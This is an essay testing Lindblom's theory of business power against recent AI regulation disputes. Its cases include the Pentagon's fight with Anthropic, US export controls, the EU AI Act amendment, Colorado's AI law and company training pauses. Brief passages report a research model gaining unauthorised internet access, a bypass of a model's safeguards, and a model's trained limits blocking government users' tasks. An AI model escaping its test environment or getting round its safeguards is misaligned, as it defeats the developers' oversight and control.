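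The new Congress will be another test of Lindblom's argument. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms. If investors were reacting to the prospect of stricter rules, the punishment came before anyone had passed a law. But the sell-off does not show that investment has fallen, and markets often move for several reasons at once. Democratic leaders had plans for AI before the election. If they now drop the parts that investors fear and cite the sell-off as a reason, they will be doing what Lindblom expected of officials.

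## Can states discipline technology companies?

Governments can also control companies without passing new legislation, by fining them, stopping them from selling shares or refusing to buy from them. If Lindblom was right, officials should hesitate to punish companies whose investment they need. Yet since 2020, China and the United States have both punished some of their most valuable technology companies. How strongly this counts against his argument depends on which side could end the relationship, what the state gave up, and whether it punished one company or a whole industry.

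### China's crackdown

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. Officials had a plausible reason besides anger at the speech, since Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. Banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted.

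Regulators then acted against other companies. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pressing merchants not to sell through its rivals. The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York that June, and within days regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later they fined it 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for mishandling personal data. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people, and its founder said it had lost 90% of its market value.

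The companies had few exit options because their shoppers, passengers and pupils were in China. Their foreign shareholders could sell, and many did. Chinese technology companies lost well over $1 trillion in market value, and Alibaba's shares fell by about four-fifths between October 2020 and October 2022. The state disciplined several industries at once, and in doing so gave up foreign capital and many graduate jobs.

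That is more than most democracies have attempted, but it cannot refute a theory about polyarchies. Chinese leaders do not face elections. They can also tell state banks to lend and state-owned companies to build, so they have less need to induce private firms to invest. Block's scenario begins with a flight from the currency, which China's controls on moving money abroad prevent. China's boldness towards business is consistent with Lindblom's reasoning, which implies that a government with these powers will be bolder than one without them.

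### Why Beijing softened

In March 2022, during a steep fall in Chinese share prices, Vice-Premier Liu He promised market-friendly policies and an early end to the campaign against internet platforms. Hong Kong's index of technology shares rose 22% that day. In January 2023 a senior financial official said the correction of the platforms' financial businesses was largely complete. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, and encouraged them to show what they could do. Two months later China adopted a law to promote the private economy, which provides for equal treatment of private firms and protection from arbitrary fines, and also affirms the leadership of the Communist Party.

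The order of events looks like the market prison Lindblom described. The government attacked business, investors fled, jobs disappeared and the government relented. By June 2023 youth unemployment in Chinese cities had passed 21%, and the government stopped publishing the figure for several months. Chinese officials had no election to lose, so if falling investment did put pressure on them, it must have been through lost jobs, lost tax revenue and the fear of unrest.

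But cities were also under repeated lockdowns in 2022, and the property market had collapsed. According to China's National Bureau of Statistics, private investment fell by 0.4% in 2023 but grew by about 9% excluding property development. Property therefore accounted for most of the slump in private investment. State-controlled investment rose by more than 6% that year, so the government was partly doing what Kalecki recommended and replacing private spending with its own.

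The government also had reasons to relent that were unrelated to punishment. It may have achieved its aims, since by 2023 Alibaba had stopped demanding exclusivity and Ma had given up control of Ant. American limits on chip exports had made Chinese technology companies more useful to the state. Xi's guests in 2025 included the founders of the AI company DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, whose products mattered to the rivalry with the United States.

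The legal scholar Angela Zhang offers a more political explanation in *High Wire* (2024), arguing that Chinese regulation swings between neglect, sudden harshness and retreat. Once top leaders signal displeasure, every agency rushes to show zeal, and bad news about the results reaches the leaders slowly. If so, investors may have influenced policy only after the damage was too large to hide.

Beijing changed its tone and promised more predictable treatment, but it did not repay the fines or repeal the ban on for-profit tutoring in school subjects, and Ant had still not gone public when Ma met Xi in 2025. This softening is fairly good evidence that even an authoritarian government wants private companies to be confident, but it is weak evidence that falling investment forced the government to change course, because most of the policies survived.

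### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The American contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for the right to put Anthropic's model Claude to "all lawful uses". The armed forces and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that Congress had not foreseen when it wrote existing law.

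Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The second threat also relied on an exception to Lindblom's premise that governments cannot command firms to produce, since American law gives the president some power to do so for defence. Hegseth did not use that power. It is harder to compel a company to adapt and support a model than to deliver steel, and he believed he could buy a similar product elsewhere.

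Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it". Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

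### Two laws and four rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which sent the company to two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocked one designation and both bans while the case continued |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the designation and both bans |
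| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

The law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law applied in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns the risk that "any person" may do so or "otherwise manipulate" it. Two of the three judges decided that manipulation need not involve bad intent, so a supplier that openly restricts its product can fall under the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade association that supported Anthropic, she thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception.

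The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and wording does not explain that disagreement. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She cited the memo in which Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term.

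The courts also emphasised different facts about Claude. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic trains limits into the model and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin noted that the best-known refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She added that once the military installs a model, Anthropic cannot see it, alter it or shut it down. Both sets of facts can be true, since training may lead a model to refuse a task even when Anthropic can no longer interfere.

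The September ruling left the Pentagon free to keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

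### Who could do without whom?

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. On 31 August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By 11 September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic within weeks (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of a BBC report, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. The Pentagon missed its target by about five weeks because Claude ran inside several systems, including Maven, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence.

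The switch took seven months, much longer than replacing an office chatbot but short for military procurement. The Pentagon gave up a tool it rated highly and put its staff to considerable trouble, but it does not seem to have gone without AI for long.

Other parts of the government were less willing to stop working with Anthropic. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, with unusual abilities in cybersecurity. Within two weeks Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. An agency can choose among several suppliers for a chatbot that summarises documents, but there may be only one supplier of the best model for finding flaws in software. How much the state depends on a company can therefore vary between agencies and change with each new model.

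Anthropic could do without the Pentagon more easily than the Pentagon may have expected. The company told Lin that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars in revenue during 2026, and that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Investors nevertheless valued it at $965 billion in May, two months after the designation. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic as a supplier and damaged the company's reputation, but Anthropic still refused to drop either of the restrictions the Pentagon wanted removed.

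### The June export controls

A different department, Commerce, got more from Anthropic in less than three weeks. On 12 June, it used its powers over exports that affect national security to order the company to stop giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. These were Mythos 5, available only to selected users, and Fable 5, a public version with added safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

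Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. In its public statement, the company called the weakness narrow and said the same method would unlock similar abilities in competing models, which the government had not acted against. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

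After about ten days the government restored access to Mythos for more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Anthropic also promised to develop, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common way of scoring how serious a weakness is.

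These commitments were real but did not completely change Anthropic's policy, since it had already agreed in 2024 to give a federal institute early access to its models. Politico had reported that the administration first asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that he resisted. But he had no way around an order. Export controls apply to the technology wherever it is, so Anthropic could not have avoided them by serving the models from another country. Its customers could switch to a competitor the same day. It had also just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and few investors would want a company whose best product the government might turn off at any moment.

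Anthropic's different responses in February and June fit Culpepper and Reinke's explanation of why HSBC could defy its government in 2008 but the big American banks could not. Anthropic could afford to lose one customer, even a very large one, but not every customer for its best models. The demands also differed. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon two principles that the company called essential to its purpose, whereas the Commerce Department wanted more safety testing, which Anthropic already favoured.

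Anthropic's promises are enough to explain the quick reversal. Lutnick did not cite fear for the industry as a reason, though critics raised that fear. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, said the order would make investors doubt that American AI firms were a safe investment and might send Chinese-born researchers home. The government also had something to lose while the order was in force, because its own agencies were among the first to get Mythos back.

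### One firm or an industry?

A defender of Lindblom can reply that what happened to Anthropic is consistent with his theory, because officials need investment from business in general and can punish any one company as long as others will take its place. Hegseth said almost as much when he mentioned his other vendors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to the Clearinghouse summary, the appeals court in April weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement. The administration was also trying to protect AI companies from state laws at the time, so its hostility to Anthropic did not indicate hostility to the industry.

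The reply is sound, but it could be used to explain away any case, as "secondary issue" can, so it should at least be testable. If officials punish only companies they can replace, they should hold back when a measure would hit every leading developer at once. The events of June are a rough test. If Anthropic was right that competing models had the same weakness, a government concerned only with security should have restricted them too. The government did not, which is consistent with the reply. But officials may have thought Mythos more dangerous than its rivals, or they may have disliked Anthropic, whose policies some of the president's advisers had attacked for months.

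Punishing one company can also frighten others. Four trade associations supported Anthropic in court, including TechNet, which had opposed California's safety bills. In a passage that Lin quotes, they said that contracts had been ended, partnerships had been frozen, and members were unsure which rules applied to products built with help from Anthropic's models. CCIA warns that under the September ruling the government could treat an ordinary licensing term as a security risk. The Associated Press's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* quotes CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, complaining after the April ruling of "substantial business uncertainty" at a time when American companies were competing to lead in AI.

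If many investors had shared that worry, the punishment of Anthropic should have reduced investment in the whole industry. There is no sign that it did, since American investment in information processing equipment was still growing rapidly in the third quarter. Investors seem to have regarded the dispute as Anthropic's problem, so officials faced little economic damage from it and learned little about how much damage a wider measure would do.

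The government did discipline the industry as a whole in January, when Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts must permit "any lawful use". The other large developers seem to have accepted this. But the Pentagon imposed the rule as a customer, and it was a weak test of Lindblom's view that business would defend its profits and its freedom to run its own affairs. Agreeing cost the companies little money, and most suppliers do not expect to control a product after they have sold it. The Chinese tutoring ban was a far more severe test because it wiped out most of an industry's profits overnight, but China is a country without elections.

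### Coercion is not the same as democratic control

Hegseth defended his decision by writing that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Lindblom too objected to executives who make public decisions without answering to the public. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on practical grounds, arguing that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it relies on reserves control over lawful uses. The supplier's reasons, however good, make little difference to a commander who cannot know in advance whether a system will work.

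This is a strong argument for buying from another company, which Lin's judgment left the Pentagon free to do, but a poor one for telling thousands of contractors to cut every commercial tie with Anthropic. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Henderson called the decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

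Democratic control requires more than an elected government that can hurt a company. Legislators should make the rules in public and apply them to every company in the same position. Officials should have to give reasons, and someone independent should be able to check them. Hegseth and Trump announced their bans on social media before anyone had written the memo meant to justify them, and the record contains no discussion of milder measures. The Commerce Department's June letter did not specify the security concern. China halted Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to begin and abolished an industry's profits by decree. In each case, a company trying to obey the law could not have known beforehand what the government would do.

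The public did not gain control over the questions in dispute either. Congress is responsible for deciding how far the government may use AI to watch its own citizens, but Anthropic tried to settle part of that question in a contract, and Hegseth tried to settle it by insisting on whatever existing law allows. Voters would have had little say whichever of them prevailed.

Giving officials discretion may even strengthen the ties between government and business that Lindblom worried about. A company can hire a lawyer to help it follow a published rule, but if it depends on an official's goodwill, it has to cultivate the official. After June, Anthropic promised closer collaboration, and its competitors could see reason to do the same. Companies in this position may obey officials on matters the officials care about, such as military contracts or the tone of an executive's speeches, while keeping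 their privileges on taxes, working conditions and investment.

But a government with no discretion could not respond quickly to a danger that nobody had foreseen. If a new model turned out to be capable of serious harm, Congress could take months to act. Anthropic accepts this in principle, but says the weakness in Fable would not have met the standard that its draft bill later set for blocking a model. A better arrangement might let officials act at once but require them to publish their reasons within days, treat similar models alike and defend the order in court.

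### What a refutation would look like

None of these cases meets all the conditions for a clear refutation of Lindblom. Such a case would have to come from a democracy, because his argument depends on officials who can lose elections. The measure would have to cover a whole industry and take away something it values, such as profits or control over what it builds. Officials would have to expect investment to fall, see it fall enough for voters to notice, keep the measure, and survive the next election. The country also could not be in a major war or a depression, when Block expected investors to lose their veto. The appeals court mentioned an "active military conflict" in April, but that conflict was far smaller than the wars Block had in mind.

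Suppose Congress required a licence to train any frontier model, and developers and cloud companies responded by cancelling data centres in Virginia and Texas. Construction workers lost their jobs and share prices fell. If Congress still kept the licence, and the members who supported it held their seats, that would be strong evidence against Lindblom's account of what officials fear. One such case might be luck, since a popular president or a weak opposition can save almost any policy, but three or four in different countries would be very hard to attribute to luck.

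If investment did not fall, the licence would show only that officials can regulate the industry more strictly than its warnings suggest. A defender of Lindblom could still say that the companies had "enough", unless economists had predicted before the vote how far the law would reduce investment.

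## Are mistakes that favour business harder to correct?

Legislators can't know in advance exactly how strict an AI rule should be, so many rules will start out too lax or too strict. Incrementalism relies on later steps to correct them, but Lindblom's argument implies that officials who fear losing investment will be slower to tighten a lax rule than to relax a strict one. Companies also know what a strict rule costs them and can hire people to get it changed, whereas the people a lax rule fails to protect may not know what harmed them.

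### How different repair rates add up

Suppose a country adopts ten rules a year that are too strict and ten that are too lax. Each year officials have an 80% chance of correcting any given rule that is too strict, but only a 20% chance of correcting one that is too lax. A rule with a probability *p* of correction each year goes uncorrected for 1/*p* years on average, which is 1.25 years for the strict rules and 5 for the lax ones. Once the totals settle, the number of uncorrected rules equals the number adopted each year multiplied by the average time they go uncorrected. The country then has 12.5 rules that are too strict and 50 that are too lax, although its legislators had no bias when they wrote them.

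These rates are only illustrative, and two rival views of government imply different ones. On one view, a fragmented government protects any existing rule, strict or lax, because many people can block a change. Baumgartner and colleagues found stalemate on most of the Washington issues they studied, which fits this view.

The other view is that strict rules acquire defenders too. The staff who enforce a rule want to keep it, as do the people it protects. Companies that have paid to comply may not want newcomers to escape the expense. In 1958, for example, Congress banned the use of any amount of a food additive that caused cancer in animals. Chemists later learned to detect traces far too small to matter, but some pesticide residues stayed under the ban until 1996, despite years of industry complaints.

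| Who affects repair most | Strict errors repaired each year | Lax errors repaired each year | Average life, strict and lax | Lax errors for each strict one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 80% | 20% | 1.25 and 5 years | 4 |
| People who can block any change | 20% | 20% | 5 and 5 years | 1 |
| Agencies and beneficiaries | 20% | 40% | 5 and 2.5 years | 0.5 |

In all three cases, officials end up repairing ten strict errors and ten lax ones a year, because repairs keep pace with new mistakes once the totals have settled. A researcher who only counted amendments would therefore miss any bias, which shows up in how long mistakes last.

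### Leaded petrol

A General Motors laboratory discovered in December 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned the fuel. The manufacturer suspended sales the next May while a committee chosen by the Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might be harmful and wanted the government to keep studying the question. The government left the research largely to scientists paid by the industry, who dominated the field for about four decades.

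In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to start reducing lead in gasoline. Manufacturers sued, and an appeals court upheld the order in 1976 by five votes to four. The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits in 1982 but tightened them after public health researchers objected. The agency cut the limit by about 90% in 1985, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. The first federal limit came 47 years after the committee's report, and the ban 70 years after.

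The delay fits a lopsided system, but industry pressure does not explain all of it. Scientists could not show until the 1970s how much small amounts of lead harm children. Carmakers also helped to end the use of lead. They began fitting most new American cars with catalytic converters for the 1975 model year to meet Congress's emissions limits, and lead ruins a converter. General Motors, which had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol. Pluralists would expect a rule to change when business divides in this way.

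Correction can also be fast. In autumn 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died, many of them children. Federal law did not require safety tests before a medicine was sold, and a stricter bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938, within nine months of the first deaths, Congress passed a law requiring drug companies to show that a new product was safe before they sold it. In the same years, the federal government left leaded petrol unregulated. The medicine killed people within days and doctors could trace the deaths to one product, whereas lead harmed nearly everyone a little. This difference suggests that governments are slowest to correct a lax rule when the people it harms cannot tell that they are being harmed.

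### Europe's amendment to the AI Act

The European Union loosened and tightened its AI Act in a single amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, which were due to apply that August. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendment also bans "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Those bans apply from December 2026.

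Technology companies had asked for a delay. *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, compares the industry's requests with what the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The trade association DigitalEurope wanted the high-risk duties to start at least 12 months after technical standards were published, and Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. According to Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package*, the Commission firmly and publicly denied that it would delay the Act, then changed course after intense lobbying and apparent pressure from the Trump administration.

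The official explanation in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is instead that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a good reason to wait, since a company can hardly follow a standard that does not exist, but it does not show that the duties were too strict. More than 40 associations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, had opposed any simplification. They saw no "credible evidence" that it was necessary, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

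The industry did not get everything it wanted. DigitalEurope had asked for an end to the mandatory registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed ending it only for systems that their makers judged not to be high-risk. The final law still requires these systems to be registered, but with less information.

The cost to major companies explains part of the difference between the delay and the ban. Companies whose systems are not designed to make such images have to take reasonable precautions against producing them, which many large developers were already doing. The high-risk duties would have cost far more. But xAI, a frontier company, did have something to lose from the ban, because it followed a scandal over the company's chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

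The delay also helped frontier companies less than the lobbying might suggest. Many of the high-risk duties fall on banks, employers and makers of specialised software, and Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025) mentions a letter from 46 European chief executives as part of the pressure on Brussels. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, had applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not suspend them. Those duties would have been the obvious ones to postpone if the aim had been to spare frontier companies in particular.

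Visibility explains the difference about as well as cost does. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image can find out and complain, but someone rejected for a job by a biased program may never learn why. Because the ban was cheaper for most companies and also easier for voters to understand, we cannot tell from the European case which mattered more.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

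In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which aimed to prevent AI from discriminating when companies or public bodies use it in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers and users of such systems would have had to assess them and disclose the results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill. He signed it but wrote to legislators that he was worried about its effect on the industry, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. He was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which left time to change it.

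Within weeks Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise it. They mentioned businesses' warnings about lost jobs and trouble raising capital, and said they wanted Colorado to attract investment. Lindblom would have expected officials to reason this way, though by then companies had been lobbying them for weeks.

The revision still took two years, partly because unions and consumer groups defended the law. In August 2025 legislators came close to a deal that these groups and many businesses could accept. It fell apart within a day, mainly over how far developers and users of AI should be liable for discrimination. The Colorado Sun (2025) quotes Rodriguez: "big tech didn't like the bill". The legislature only moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* describes this as a victory for the law,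 because all its core provisions survived. But none of them applied in the meantime, so companies that disliked them could reject a compromise and wait.

In April 2026 xAI sued to overturn the law as unconstitutionally vague, and the federal Justice Department joined the case. Meanwhile, a working group that Polis had convened was preparing a replacement. The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 in less than two weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) explains that the 2024 law will therefore never take effect.

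Rodriguez called the replacement "more of a notice bill" in KUNC's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026). Companies no longer have to assess their systems and report to the attorney general. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), they must tell people when they use AI to influence an important decision. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask for a human review, and must receive within 30 days a plain description of what the AI did. The duties start in January 2027. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before suing.

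The argument then moved to the attorney general's detailed rules. An October 2026 draft would make companies name the sources of the personal data they use, including individual data brokers. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the law does not require this much detail, and asked for at least another twelve months. The privacy group EPIC and two allies wanted stronger rules. So far the attorney general has interpreted a weakened law strictly, which fits the rival claim that agencies defend strict rules, but the final text is not settled.

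It isn't clear that the 2024 law was a mistake. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought its enforcement provisions were very weak, while the Chamber of Commerce thought the whole bill would stifle innovation. Experience with the law might have shown who was right, but legislators replaced it before it could be tested in practice. The European Union likewise postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they had applied to any company. In both places the evidence about costs was mostly forecasts, many of them from the companies that would have to pay, and there could be no evidence of benefits yet. Officials can rarely correct a lax rule so early, because its harms appear only after it has been in force for a while. Companies also have most to gain from challenging a rule in this period, since investors may already be reacting to its announcement.

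Illinois offers a counterexample. In July 2026 it adopted a law that requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). California's legislature had deleted an audit requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier. The same few companies sell their models in both states, so one state can partly make up for what another left out. Fragmented government can protect a lax rule in one place, but it also lets critics seek a stricter one elsewhere, which helps to explain why companies want Congress to override state laws.

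### When companies correct themselves

A developer can also decide that its precautions are too lax and tighten them without waiting for a legislature. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI (2026) says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

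On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the decision.

Eleven days is extremely fast compared with the time it took to phase out leaded petrol. But OpenAI had its own reasons to hurry, since a model that escapes its test environment can damage the company's systems and reputation. OpenAI also decided for itself when the repair was good enough to resume. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence that a company will accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety, because competitors could use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

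Anthropic's six-week delay may have done little to postpone the dangers of AI in general. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and no other company was obliged to stop. Even if the estimate were five times too low, the gain would be about two weeks. But postponement was not Amodei's only aim, and a delay of any length would be worthwhile if Anthropic used it to fix a serious weakness in the next model.

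To gain much more time, several companies would have to slow down together, and competition law makes that risky. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

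Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and a company is normally free to slow down on its own, as Anthropic did two months after the suit. But, as the case suggests, subscribers can claim a loss as soon as a better model is delayed, whereas people whom a hasty release might injure usually cannot sue until they are injured.

The companies' legal position only partly fits the claim that business holds a privileged position. If competition law is too strict about safety talks, at least one powerful company wants a strict rule relaxed and has not got its way. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though they would welcome guidance from regulators. They have reason to be careful, because companies that agree to release fewer models could also use the agreement to charge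 more.

### A record of rule changes

To settle the dispute, researchers would need a list of AI rules from many states and countries, including rules that never made the news. For each rule, they would record when evidence of a mistake first appeared and when officials corrected it. They would have to include mistakes that nobody has corrected yet, because leaving them out would make it seem that overly lax rules are corrected sooner than they are. They should also separate rules that legislators changed before the rules took effect from those they changed after seeing results.

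The hardest part of answering this question would be deciding what counts as a mistake. Companies call a rule too strict while campaigners call it too lax, so researchers cannot rely on either group's judgement. Independent reviewers could set limits in advance on compliance costs and harm, then judge each rule without knowing who had lobbied for what.

Lindblom's argument would gain support if rules that were too lax took longer to correct than rules that were too strict, and if the gap grew with the profits and investment at stake even when the harms were equally visible. If both kinds of error lasted equally long, a better explanation would be that many people can block any change. If the strict errors lasted longer, agencies and the people who benefit from the rules would be more responsible for the delay.

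Colorado may produce some of this record. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Governor Polis signed a law requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years on the same day he signed the new AI law. He said he was excited to "lower the cost of doing business". If the reviewers ask only what a rule costs, they will find only the rules that are too strict. They could also find rules that are too lax if they looked at complaints and injuries that a stricter rule might have prevented.

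## Would public compute and public AI reduce the dependence?

Officials who leave lax rules in place for fear of losing investment would have less reason to do so if they needed the companies less. Many critics of AI companies therefore want the public to own computers, models or shares. At the end of *Politics and Markets*, Lindblom proposed instead that government keep relying on private firms but pay them to accept control, as it pays defence contractors.

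### Buying control

Under Lindblom's proposal, government would guarantee the profits of a company, which would still sell to ordinary customers. In return, officials could steer decisions that managers now make alone, such as how fast to grow and how much energy to use. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, compared the proposal with the American defence industry, which he knew from his work at the Rand Corporation, a research organisation that advises the military.

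McNaugher agreed that the Pentagon can control its contractors. Each armed service employs people to check the companies' costs and decisions, in what he called a "parallel hierarchy" to the companies' own managers. But he thought many contractors put up with this because they have no other customers. Companies with other customers are harder to recruit. In the early years of nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission offered firms assured profits to build experimental plants, without extensive government control. Only a few accepted, and without much enthusiasm.

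He also used Lindblom's account of executives against him. Lindblom thought managers treat making profits as a kind of game and want the privilege of playing it. If so, officials who take over a manager's decisions take away the game, and a guaranteed profit may not make up for the loss.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports McNaugher's argument. The contract was worth at most $200 million, a little over 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That was too little for the Pentagon to get two restrictions removed, because Anthropic had plenty of other customers.

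McNaugher also doubted that the new agencies would obey elected officials. In the early 1970s David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told the services to set a strict cost for each weapon and accept lower performance if necessary. As the weapons neared production, the services began paying extra for performance again. McNaugher feared that this "bureaucratic veto" would do more damage than the business veto it replaced. This objection is weaker than the one about price, because he admitted that much of the overspending came from the military's demand for the most advanced equipment, and under Lindblom's scheme government would not be ordering the products.

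### What a public alternative would change

A government does not have to control a company it can do without. A government with its own computers or models can refuse a supplier's terms. Its staff learn what a service costs to provide and how the technology works, so they depend less on companies to explain it. Researchers can also study questions that no company wants to pay for, including questions about faults in the companies' own products.

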